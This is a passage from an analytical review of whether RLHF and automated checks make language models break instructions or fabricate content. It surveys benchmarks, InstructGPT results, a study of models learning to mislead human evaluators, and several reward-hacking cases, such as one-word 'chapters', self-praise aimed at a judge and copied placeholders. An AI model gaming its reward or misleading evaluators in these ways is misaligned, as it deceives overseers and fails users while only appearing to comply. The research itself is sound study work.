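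Selecting raters for agreement with the designers can penalise careful applicants. If the designers skim an example and miss an unsupported claim, an applicant who reads the source and rejects the answer loses points for disagreeing. Selection would favour careful raters only if the designers had checked their own examples carefully.

### How reward models score broken constraints

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) tests whether reward models can recognize the best of several answers. Its Precise Instruction Following subset has 160 prompts, most of them real user requests with an added constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u". Each prompt has four answers, and programs confirm that only one meets the constraint. A reward model succeeds if it gives the compliant answer the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

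All four answers to a prompt come from the same language model, which keeps their quality roughly equal. If a weak model had written the compliant answer and a strong model the others, a reward model could reasonably prefer a good answer that broke the constraint to a poor one that met it. Using one model also avoids a bias the researchers found in a separate test, where reward models tended to rank text from their own underlying language model more highly than other reward models did.

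The table shows success rates on five of the benchmark's six subsets. The Focus subset tests whether a model can reject answers that stray from the question.

| Model | Precise instructions | Factuality | Math | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (as a judge) | 61.9 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 (as a judge) | 41.9 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 |
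| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 41.9 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 40.3 | 73.7 | 70.5 | 94.2 | 93.2 |

All 21 of the leading models that the paper lists scored lowest on precise instruction following. They scored higher on Focus, a pattern similar to that of human raters, who almost always noticed an answer to the wrong question but missed many finer errors.

These models still favour compliance on average. If the multiple-answer version of the Bradley-Terry formula holds, picking the compliant answer 42% of the time from four options is equivalent to picking it about 68% of the time from two. A reward model like this would usually push a language model towards obeying the constraint, though many of its signals would be wrong.

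However, the benchmark largely excludes the cases in which the hypothesis predicts trouble. Malik and colleagues removed constraints that greatly reduced the quality of the answers, and confirmed by hand that compliance had not made the remaining answers worse. This makes the test fair, but it also means that breaking a constraint seldom makes an answer more attractive (in the footbridge formula, *d* is close to 0).

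### Pairs with one broken constraint

In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) vary how badly an answer fails. They had GPT-4o write eight answers to each instruction, then paired an answer that met every constraint with an answer that broke at least one. Their benchmark, the reward-model version of IFBench, has 444 such pairs. The constraints cover content and style as well as length, format and keywords.

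The table shows how often each system preferred the compliant answer, depending on how many constraints the other answer broke. Guessing would give 50%.

| System | Three or more broken (47 pairs) | Two broken (133 pairs) | One broken (264 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 87.2% | 68.4% | 56.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 78.7% | 69.2% | 53.8% |
| ArmoRM | 72.3% | 66.2% | 59.5% |
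| GPT-4o (as a judge) | 85.1% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| o3-mini (as a judge) | 81.9% | 76.3% | 64.6% |
| ArmoRM with added checks | 78.7% | 69.2% | 78.0% |

Several systems did little better than guessing when an answer broke only one constraint, and these answers are also the most likely to look compliant. With 264 pairs, a score below about 56% is hard to distinguish from chance.

A reward model can have near-chance accuracy without favouring breaches. Its scores may depend on other differences between the answers, which favour the compliant one about half the time. INF-ORM preferred the non-compliant answer in 46% of the single-breach pairs. If those answers tended to be longer or more detailed, the result would support the hypothesis. If they had nothing in common, the reward model would add noise to training without teaching the model to break constraints. Peng and colleagues say that reward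 models often favour long and detailed answers, but their accuracy scores do not show whether this preference caused the errors.

The last row of the table shows results for their system, RewardAgent. A language model reads the instruction, extracts the constraints that a program can test, and writes a short Python script for each one. If a script crashes, the model gets the error message and tries to fix the code. Each working script returns 1 if the answer meets its constraint and 0 otherwise, and the system adds the average of these results to the reward model's score. A separate component checks facts.

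The full system chose the compliant answer in 75.5% of all pairs. This fell to 60.4% when the researchers removed the instruction checker, but only to 73.6% when they removed the fact checker. Most of the improvement therefore came from programmatic checks, so the evidence needed to choose correctly could be found in the answers with little effort. But such scripts cannot check whether the footbridge text states a reason for the closure, and they could still give full marks to an answer that breaks only a content constraint.

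### Whether reward models inherit these errors from people

Reward models may overlook breaches because human raters did, but results on the precise instructions in RewardBench 2 do not fit this hypothesis well. Reward models often fail on constraints in this subset, and some of these are easy for people to check. One prompt requires an emoji at the end of every sentence, and a person can see at a glance that a paragraph has only one. Difficulty of checking therefore cannot explain why a reward model would overlook missing emoji. The subset as a whole is not a clean test, however, because other constraints, such as avoiding a letter, are more tedious for people to check.

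Some of the reward models were also trained on preference data with little or no human judgement. Malik and colleagues trained several on 270,000 comparisons made by GPT-4o. Those with no other preference data scored between 31.9% and 45.0% on precise instructions. Hurried human raters cannot have directly caused these models' errors, but GPT-4o may have. It did little better than chance on the single-breach pairs in IFBench.

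Using a larger model did not improve scores on precise instructions either. With the same training data, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 70B scored 81.3% on factuality, compared with 74.3% for one based on the 8B version. On precise instructions, the larger model scored 41.9% and the smaller one 44.4%, a difference well within the noise for 160 prompts. If the smaller model's only problem were an inability to detect breaches, we would expect the larger one to do better. Its failure to do so suggests that the preference data contain little information about constraints, perhaps because few of the prompts include them.

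A low score on a benchmark like this may also matter less in training than it appears. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting model with PPO. Among the reward models that came from the same family as the language model and were trained on prompts matching those used for PPO, overall benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69, yet the resulting language models all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on nine tasks. That average could hide a change in how often a model breaks constraints, however, so this does not show that the reward models' errors were harmless.

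### Language models as judges

Unlike an ordinary reward model, a language model acting as a judge can follow instructions about how to evaluate. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much such guidance helps. For each subset, a strong language model studied 100 examples, along with the correct choices and earlier judgements, and wrote a reusable procedure and a set of principles. The researchers then gave this guidance to the judge without retraining it, and tested the judge on new examples.

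On the precise-instruction subset of RewardBench 2, the guidance raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 45.0% to 76.1%. The judge could evidently recognize many breaches it had previously overlooked or discounted. The smaller Qwen3-8B improved only from 30.0% to 42.8%, so limited ability probably explains more of its errors.

DeepSeek's gain resembles the improvement the hypothesis predicts when a hurried rater starts to check. But the guidance may have instructed the judge to put constraints ahead of general quality, as well as how to check them. A judge that had already detected the missing emoji but given it little weight would improve from the change in priority alone. Human raters' judgments are ambiguous in the same way. The held-out test also had only about 60 prompts.

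Judges can also report breaches that did not happen. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play a customer and find cases in which a flight-booking agent broke its operating rules. Programs checked 16 of the 20 rules. A judge that relied partly on a language model checked the other four, which covered whether the agent mentioned premium options, suggested a return trip, got explicit confirmation before changing a booking, and kept internal pricing private.

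Two of the researchers then labelled 208 of the judge's cases. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.985, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The judge matched their labels in only 39.6% of cases, for a kappa of 0.084. Most of the breaches it reported were false alarms. The researchers confirmed 65% of its reports about premium options, 18% about internal pricing, 12% about return trips and none about missing confirmation.

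The annotators had designed the study and knew the rules well, so their near-perfect agreement shows that careful people could apply the rules consistently, but not how accurate ordinary raters would be. The judge's low score is consistent with the leniency seen in comparisons of answers. Mishra and colleagues asked whether a particular rule had been broken, which may encourage a judge to find a fault, while choosing the best answer draws attention to overall quality.

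False alarms became more common when the researchers rewarded the simulated customer for finding breaches and trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares the rewards of several attempts. Reports of missing confirmation rose from 133 to 302 during training, and a programmatic check confirmed none of them. The customer had learned to produce conversations that misled the judge. Training with DPO, which uses only the ranking of the best and worst attempts, did not produce this rise.

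The kind of error the judge made therefore determined what training amplified. A judge that misses broken rules could reward an agent for breaking them, while one that reports nonexistent violations could penalize an agent for complying. The penalized agent might then learn to make its compliance more obvious, for example by asking the customer to confirm the same booking twice.

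## Models before and after training on human preferences

Raters and reward models both miss broken constraints, but this would do little harm if optimization did not make violations more common. The fourth link in the hypothesis, amplification, is the claim that optimization does make violations more common, so testing it means comparing a model before and after RLHF.

### InstructGPT compared with GPT-3

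OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT experiments used models far weaker than current ones. They are still useful because the contractors who ranked the answers also labelled individual outputs for broken constraints and made-up information.

Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers over GPT-3's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often than GPT-3. It made up information in 21% of its answers on closed-domain tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

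Some of the published answers show faults that remained after training. One prompt supplied a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list. GPT-3 replied with a baking instruction instead of a list. InstructGPT gave the same baking instruction, then a list with quantities that do not appear in the recipe, including eight zucchini, a pound of beef and eight ounces of mushrooms.

Another prompt asked for one positive and one negative trend from a news report on jobs, with hyphens as bullet points, initial capitals and full stops. InstructGPT followed all the formatting rules, but it gave as its positive trend that recent job gains had been greater than in earlier months, while the report said that the pace of gains had slowed. The contractor who wrote the example answer for this prompt also got a fact wrong, giving an earlier figure for jobless claims as 860,000 instead of 866,000.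 Human-written examples can therefore contain errors that are tedious to find, even before people start ranking the model's answers.

Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts from a small set and did not print the SFT model's answers to them, so the examples don't show which stage of training was responsible. The gains over GPT-3 have the same limitation because they combine the effects of SFT and RLHF.

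### The SFT model made up less

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), a post that accompanied the paper, gives separate figures for the SFT model, combining results from models of three sizes.

| | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information in closed-domain answers | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
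| TruthfulQA score | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

Made-up information fell sharply to 7.8% after SFT, then more than doubled after RLHF. (The post gives InstructGPT's rate as 17.2% and the paper gives 21%, without an explanation for the difference.) Between SFT and RLHF, the score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, also roughly doubled. So RLHF made the models more likely to add content to a supplied text, the same kind of error as the inferred reason for the footbridge's closure, but it did not make them less truthful in general.

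Raters nevertheless preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model about 73% of the time. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the 73% figure covers all kinds of prompts. Summarization, extraction and questions about a supplied text made up less than 9% of the prompts used to train the reward model.

That small share suggests another explanation. Open-ended writing and brainstorming accounted for about 57% of the prompts, and fuller answers to such prompts are often better. A reward model could have learned from them to favor fuller answers, and then favored fuller summaries too. The SFT model may also have fabricated less because it wrote less. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that its answers in a separate test of toxic language may have been very short or degenerate, though they do not say this about its summaries.

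OpenAI's figures show that InstructGPT hallucinated more after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. A chart in the paper also compares SFT with RLHF on compliance with constraints, but the text does not discuss that comparison and reports an improvement only over GPT-3. The common summary that RLHF improved InstructGPT's compliance and worsened its hallucinations therefore relies on that chart for the claim about compliance.

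The SFT model is also an imperfect baseline, because raters' preferences influenced its selection. The researchers trained several versions and chose the one whose answers the reward model scored highest.

### How much the rate rose

The increase from 7.8% to 17.2% multiplies the odds of a made-up claim by about 2.5, much less than the simple theory predicts. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters' scores were best when the drift penalty β was around 0.01 to 0.02. Under the formula for the exact optimum with β = 0.02, even the modest reward lead of 0.44 from the footbridge example would multiply the odds by several billion.

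Training probably stopped well short of that optimum. The reward model may also have scored made-up content higher on some prompts and lower on others, which would give a moderate average even under strong optimization. In either case, the earlier calculations indicate the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

Raters' blind spots can also affect the choice of β. If developers choose the value that produces the highest-rated answers, and raters miss certain breaches, the procedure gives developers no reason to prefer a value that keeps those breaches rare.

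### Labels from the raters in question

Contractors judged whether InstructGPT obeyed its constraints, but the hypothesis assumes that raters like them don't check reliably. This matters most for the claim that compliance improved. Suppose two models each break a constraint in 40% of their answers, and raters notice 60% of the breaches in the plainer model's answers but only 30% in the more polished model's. The raters would report breach rates of 24% and 12%, so the rate would appear to halve even though both models broke the constraint equally often.

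This bias would have the opposite effect on the figures for made-up information. If raters miss more errors in RLHF answers because those answers look better, the true increase was larger than the reported rise from 7.8% to 17.2%. The reported rise is therefore fairly good evidence of a real change.

Ouyang and colleagues also asked contractors who had produced no training data to compare the models. These contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors who had produced training data, which rules out that the model had merely learned one group's tastes. The comparison would not reveal errors that both groups missed.

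In some of the InstructGPT tests, programs scored the answers instead of raters. In SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC, a model answers questions about a supplied passage, and the prompt tells it what to reply if the passage does not contain the answer. The F1 score measures how closely the words of the answer match a reference answer, so unnecessary additions lower it. The table shows the largest models' scores when the prompt contained no worked examples.

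| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF alone | RLHF plus ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| QuAC | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |

Optimizing for the reward alone lowered the F1 scores on SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC by more than ten points from the SFT level. Mixing in training on ordinary text, as in the final InstructGPT models, removed the drop on SQuAD 2.0 and most of it on QuAC. Because these scores don't depend on a rater, they usefully support the idea that optimization can pull a model away from short answers based on a text. But an invented claim and a correct answer in a longer sentence can both lower F1, and the smallest model's SQuAD 2.0 score rose from 36.9 to 45.4.

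Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT often hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. They had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, and they suspect the reward model learned from their ratings to favour hedging in general. This case involves an over-applied instruction rather than an unchecked constraint, but it shows how a reward could spread a preference to prompts where nobody wanted it.

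### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested amplification more directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch, and used tasks with known correct answers so they could measure correctness without relying on those people's judgment.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and wrote an argument for its choice. Evaluators with access to the story had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model of similar size wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it, during which they could run the code and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, so they had a stronger reason to look for errors than raters who only pick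 the answer they prefer.

The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. The other was a general reward model trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers. The table shows how the evaluators' judgements changed after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
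|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance at judging the RLHF model's answers. They reported arguments with selective or fabricated evidence, and hard-to-read programs that passed every test the evaluator wrote but still contained errors.

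The programming task is closer to instruction hallucination than the reading task, which concerns whether answers are correct rather than whether constraints are broken. A problem description is a set of requirements, and a program that handles simple inputs but fails on difficult ones has high apparent compliance.

The paper also gives the clearest evidence on how people check a model's work. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest of the roughly 34 tests available for each problem. The evaluators had ten minutes, relevant training and a financial incentive, but they still judged programs largely by whether the code passed easy tests. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with the model's reward (0.59) than with full correctness (0.49).

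However, the researchers built that weakness into the reward. The experiment shows what a model learns if the reward copies raters' shallow checks, but not that a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons would copy them. The reading task was supposed to provide that evidence.

### The reanalysis

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found two serious problems with the reading task. They had meant to build on the experiment, but when they reran it, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the original study's SFT model chose B 88.5% of the time.

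The model seldom had enough of the story to do better. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to 482. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still settled the question. In 86% to 88% of cases it did not. (GPT-4o picked the right answer from the full text more than 90% of the time, so it was a reasonable judge of this.)

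The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, without the story. It could assess whether an argument sounded good, but not whether the story supported it. Because the reward did not depend on finding the answer, a model that could not find it could learn little from training except how to argue.

The researchers reran the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer inputs, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% before RLHF to 72% after it, though a training curve in their appendix shows a rise from 36% to 70%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed close to 50%, the level expected from guessing.

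Switching models or adding the reasoning step could have caused part of this improvement, so another version kept both changes but shortened the stories and again withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story accounts for much of the gain. However, the reward hacking did not return.

This last result complicates the criticism a little. Chandna and colleagues measure reward hacking as a rise in the learned reward together with a fall in accuracy, but a model that is already guessing has little accuracy to lose. If it kept guessing but wrote more persuasive arguments for its guesses, this measure would not detect the change, which is what the original study found in its human evaluators. Only a new study with people could settle whether those arguments had become more misleading, and Chandna and colleagues did not run one.

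They also corrected only one of the three experiments. The task-specific reward model was missing the story too, so its results are probably also unreliable. The programming results are harder to judge. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. But most descriptions were intact, and the reward checked only two easy tests by design. I expect some of the programming effect would remain in a corrected experiment, but nobody has shown this.

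### Whether the limits were realistic

The original researchers replied that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a person who has only a few minutes and cannot check every answer against a long article. They added that reinforcement learning software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long ones.

Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned these choices and presented its set-up as standard practice. The original researchers had cited an earlier study in which human judges did not see the full story, but those judges had other information to help them decide whether an argument was correct.

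The reply is somewhat persuasive as a description of raters. Before RLHF, evaluators who had the story and three minutes were wrong about 41% to 43% of the time, not much better than chance. Access to a long text helps little without time to read it. But a reward model is not subject to fatigue, and in ordinary RLHF it receives the whole prompt, including any supplied document. A reward model without access to the story is therefore a poor stand-in for one that receives the story but was trained on the judgments of people who skimmed it.

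In the corrected experiment, the general reward model was still trained on human preference data, yet it pushed the language model towards correct answers once its input included the story. That should not have happened if hurried comparisons always produced a reward for mere plausibility. However, the reward model's prompt told it to judge whether the argument and answer were correct, which is more guidance than a reward model normally gets. Choosing between two answers is also easier than checking every claim in a summary.

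Together, the two studies support the claim that training on human preferences can make a model much more accurate when the reward reflects what makes an answer right. Without that information, the reward does not favor correctness, and training may make answers more persuasive instead. The version without reward hacking suggests that such a reward does not always lead to misleading answers, but it does not discourage them either.

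In the footbridge example, a reward model can read the five-sentence text, so it may well learn to penalize an invented repair cost, which contradicts the text. The inferred reason for the closure is harder to learn to penalize because the text makes it plausible. If raters seldom penalized such inferences, their choices would give the reward model little evidence for doing so.

### User ratings and GPT-4o

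Chandna and colleagues say that optimizing for human approval has already misled people in deployed products, but through feedback from users rather than paid raters.

The best-known case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward that had limited this behavior.

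The case shows that amplification can occur in a major product and get past a developer's tests. It is weaker evidence about compliance, because users who enjoy agreement may notice the flattery and like it, so the problem may not come from the effort of checking. Users also differ from paid raters in ways that could make their feedback more or less reliable. Someone who asked for five fields will discover a sixth when it breaks their software, but may already have given the response a thumbs-up.

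### Direct counts of compliance

The comparisons above mostly concern truth, accuracy and approval. Camassa and Shiller's test of OLMo 3.1 is closer to the fourth link because it measured whether successive versions of one model followed the same instructions. DPO raised compliance well above the SFT level, which is the opposite of amplification. However, a September 2026 report found that DPO made answers longer but not more compliant.

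These results are compatible with the InstructGPT figures. The OLMo test checked for faults that anyone could see, such as an answer in the wrong language. InstructGPT's closed-domain errors were harder to find and became more common after RLHF. The contrast fits the prediction that preference training improves compliance more when it is easy to see, but it comes from different models, methods and years. A proper test would count both kinds of fault in the same model, using programs to detect the visible ones and people with time to read the source to find the rest.

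## Training with automatic checks of compliance

If raters reward non-compliant answers because checking is slow, fast checks should help. A program can count the fields in every answer a model writes during training. In the footbridge calculation, this raises *q*, the chance of finding a breach, to 1 for the constraint on the number of fields.

### From a check to a reward

The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has four steps:

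1. A developer writes a constraint, such as "use exactly five fields", with a program that tests it, and adds the constraint to an ordinary request.
2. The model writes several answers to the resulting prompt.
3. The program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. An algorithm changes the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely.

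Most of the experiments below use GRPO for the last step. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, define the advantage of answer *i* in a group of *G* answers as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to the footbridge instruction and two of them have exactly five fields. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two passing answers each get an advantage of 1.73 and the six failing ones get −0.58. The update makes the words of the passing answers slightly more likely and those of the failing answers slightly less likely. After many updates, extra fields should become rare.

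But the program only counts fields. If one of the two passing answers includes the inferred reason for the closure, that answer still gets an advantage of 1.73. A JSON object with five empty fields would get the same advantage.

If all eight answers pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Developers therefore need constraints that the model meets only some of the time.

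### A corporate model trained three ways

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the company T-Tech runs on its own servers for more than 200 internal applications, mostly in Russian. Annotators assigned one main failure to each of 2,500 responses from the company's existing models. In 37.9% of the responses, that failure was a broken instruction. More than half of these were format errors, and the rest involved requirements such as tone or banned words.

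The researchers started with 54 handwritten constraints and used a language model to expand them to about 43,000, each with its own checking programs. To avoid rewarding the wrong behaviour, they discarded programs that failed test cases. They also had a language model describe what each program checked, and dropped the program if the description did not match the original constraint.

Tsymboi and colleagues first used SFT to train the model on answers that had passed the checks. They then tried DPO on the same instruction data, but it did not improve compliance and made answers about 1.5 times longer. They suggest that preference training may encourage long answers without reliably improving compliance.

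The hypothesis predicts a similar result, but this run is weak evidence about human raters. The instruction data were synthetic, and programs and a reward model had selected the example answers, so hurried raters probably had little influence on which answers the model learned to prefer. In Camassa and Shiller's test of OLMo, DPO raised compliance considerably, so its effect evidently depends on the data or the kind of constraint.

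The researchers next used GRPO with a reward based only on the checks. Measured compliance rose quickly, but answers became much shorter. In one example, the system instruction required an acrostic whose lines began with the letters of "EXAMPLE". The user asked how many people in a random sample of 250 Americans would be expected to have allergies, given that one in five has them. The model wrote only the seven letters, each on its own line, and didn't give the answer (50).

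The researchers had the opposite problem when they trained a smaller model for general quality, using only the score from a learned reward model. That reward model gave higher scores to long answers, and the language model learned to write extra questions of its own and answer them.

### Adding a quality score to the checks

To prevent empty answers, Tsymboi and colleagues combined the two kinds of reward:

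$$R = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > \alpha \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le \alpha \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

*V* is the reward from the checks and *S* is the reward model's score. The threshold α is the average score of eight answers that a much larger model wrote to the same prompt.

If *V* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, a good compliant answer gets 2, an answer containing only the seven letters gets 0.5, and a helpful answer that ignores the acrostic gets 0. The researchers also tried penalties based on length and on a language-model judge, but this version gave the largest and most consistent gains.

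The formula could bring back the original problem by rewarding a polished answer that fails some checks more than a plain one that passes them all. If *V* is 0.5 for the polished answer and its quality score is above the threshold, it earns 1.5, while a fully compliant answer with a score below the threshold earns 0.5.

The table compares two models that started from the same SFT model. One was trained on the general reward model's score with a penalty for length, and the other was trained on the combined reward. The quality columns come from automated judging of answers to the company's own requests and to a public set of Russian prompts.

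| Training after SFT | Compliance (Russian IFEval) | Quality, company requests | Quality, public prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.787 | 66.0 | 92.5 |
| General reward model | 0.773 | 70.7 | 95.3 |
| Checks plus quality score | 0.827 | 64.3 | 94.9 |

The general reward raised quality on both sets of prompts but did not improve compliance, which fell slightly, possibly because of noise. The combined reward raised compliance, but quality on the company's requests fell slightly.

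The two aims conflicted more clearly when the researchers trained a smaller model on several rewards at once. Rewards for following instructions and using software tools correctly raised compliance from 0.731 to 0.801. With the general reward added, compliance was 0.687, below the starting score. The conflict was less severe in a longer run from a different starting model. For the final product, the researchers trained separate models and merged their weights. The merged model scored 0.85 on the company's own compliance test, compared with 0.67 for the original Qwen3-32B without reasoning.

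This is some of the most direct evidence that a learned reward can conflict with compliance. But the reward model's training data included answers from a larger language model, so human raters may have had little influence on what it rewards. The results also come from one company and one family of models.

### When the median answer fell to 18 words

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse with public data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on IFTrain, a training set released with IFBench. Its reward is 1 if an answer meets every constraint and 1/256 otherwise, whether or not the answer addresses the request.

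The median answer length fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps. By then the reward had levelled off at its maximum. After 390 steps the median was 18 words, and 38% of answers scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words. Some consisted of empty section headings or one phrase repeated many times.

One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of the Xinhai Revolution, with no word repeated more than four times. The model answered only "China" and received full marks. Another prompt asked a counting question and required quotations nested at least three deep. The model wrote ascending numbers up to 427 inside alternating quotation marks and did not solve the problem.

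These answers satisfy the checks but would not fool a person. A rater would immediately reject a one-word chapter but might miss an inferred claim in a fluent summary. RLHF and programmatic checks therefore encourage different failures.

Goldstein and colleagues designed an alternative training set, LIFT-Train, that includes requirements for content. In a typical task, the model must write a document that follows a given outline and meets constraints on particular sections. One section might have to explain the origins of the Ice Hockey World Championships, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. Programs check the word count and language, and a language model judges the content. With this reward, the median answer length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no answer with fewer than 30 words scored 0.8 or higher.

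LIFT-Train asks for documents, which are naturally longer than answers to many of IFTrain's prompts, so the researchers also tried a version without outlines. Its constraints applied to the whole answer, as they do in IFTrain, and answers still did not collapse. This result makes it more likely that the content requirements prevented the collapse, although the topics still differed from IFTrain's.

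They say that a response with perfect formatting but no meaningful document would score close to zero. But their formula gives 10% of the score to the outline and 90% to all the other constraints, which include word counts and emoji as well as content. If half of those other constraints concerned content, an empty document that met everything else could score 55%. A content requirement can apparently help even when empty answers still earn points, as long as real answers earn more.

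The judge is also unreliable. It accepted 45 of the 78 passages that human annotators had marked as failing a content requirement, and 68 when the researchers gave it the whole response instead of the relevant part. Having to find the right passage can therefore make automatic judges less accurate too, and training with such a judge would still leave many content errors unpenalized.

### Trap instructions and a check of intent

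Another remedy is to check separately whether the answer does what the user wanted. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a blog post title in double angle brackets. A program that looks only for the brackets would accept `<<title>>`, which is just the placeholder from the instruction.

One system uses a language model to work out the purpose of the instruction and judge whether the answer achieves it. The system rewards the answer only if it passes both this check and the checks on individual constraints.

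The researchers also wrote trap instructions designed to elicit such shortcuts, and used programs to check the answers for known tricks, such as copied placeholders, dummy list entries and repetitions like "p p p" to reach a required count. Results on the traps did not affect the reward, so training did not reward the model for avoiding detection.

The intent check roughly halved the share of trap instructions that produced a known trick, from 14.53% to 7.60%. Both figures are probably too low, because they exclude tricks that the researchers did not know to look for.

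Qwen2.5-7B's compliance still improved, with its IFEval score rising from 72.6% to 83.7%. Its average on 12 tests of general ability barely changed. The full system also selects constraints of suitable difficulty, so this gain does not measure the effect of the intent check alone.

### Rubrics for requirements that programs cannot test

A simple program can't tell whether the footbridge text states a claim or only implies it. A *rubric* lets a language model judge such requirements one at a time. Zhou and colleagues assign points to each criterion, add up the points for the criteria an answer meets, and divide by the total available from criteria with positive points.

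In one example, the user asks for an introduction to reinforcement learning. A clear step-by-step structure earns 3 points, explaining the key elements earns 6, and confusing the roles of the environment and the reward loses 7. An answer that does all three gets (3 + 6 − 7)/9, or about 0.22. A rubric for the footbridge instruction could similarly deduct points for any claim not in the text.

Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B with rubric rewards. Its average score on three instruction-following benchmarks rose from 49.1 to 50.5. In another version, a larger model compared pairs of the small model's answers during training and added a constraint to the prompt whenever it could not pick the better one. The added constraints keep some difference between the rewards, which GRPO needs. With this version, the average rose to 52.0. These gains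 are modest compared with those on constraints that a program can check.

Rubrics also allow reward hacking, because a model can learn what its judge tends to accept. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by biasing a judge. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks, scoring its answers with an ordinary rubric judge and adding a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature. The table shows the model's scores on a strict test of instruction following.

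| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 31.7 |
| Ordinary judge | 33.3 |
| Bonus for specific words | 27.3 |
| Bonus for a specific format | 27.3 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 |

The self-praise result is especially relevant because a model can easily make an answer look compliant by praising it. When the judge rewarded self-praise, training made the model worse at following instructions. The bonus was large, however, given that an answer counted as successful if the ordinary judge scored it above 0.5. A real judge's bias might be much smaller.

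Models learned to exploit a bonus sooner if the feature it rewarded was already more common in successful answers. On the instruction-following tasks, they began to exploit the bonus for specific words after about 116 steps. They took 478 steps to exploit the bonus for self-praise, which was more common in unsuccessful answers. A bonus for blessing phrases had no effect on these tasks. The researchers suggest this was because the model rarely wrote such phrases, which fits Shapira and colleagues' result that training can only amplify what a model already does. If the same pattern holds for human preferences, models should quickly learn to add explanations, since these are common in good answers to ordinary questions.

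Similar problems occur without a planted bias. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a finding that models can meet a rubric's literal requirements while the overall quality of their answers falls. It proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts.

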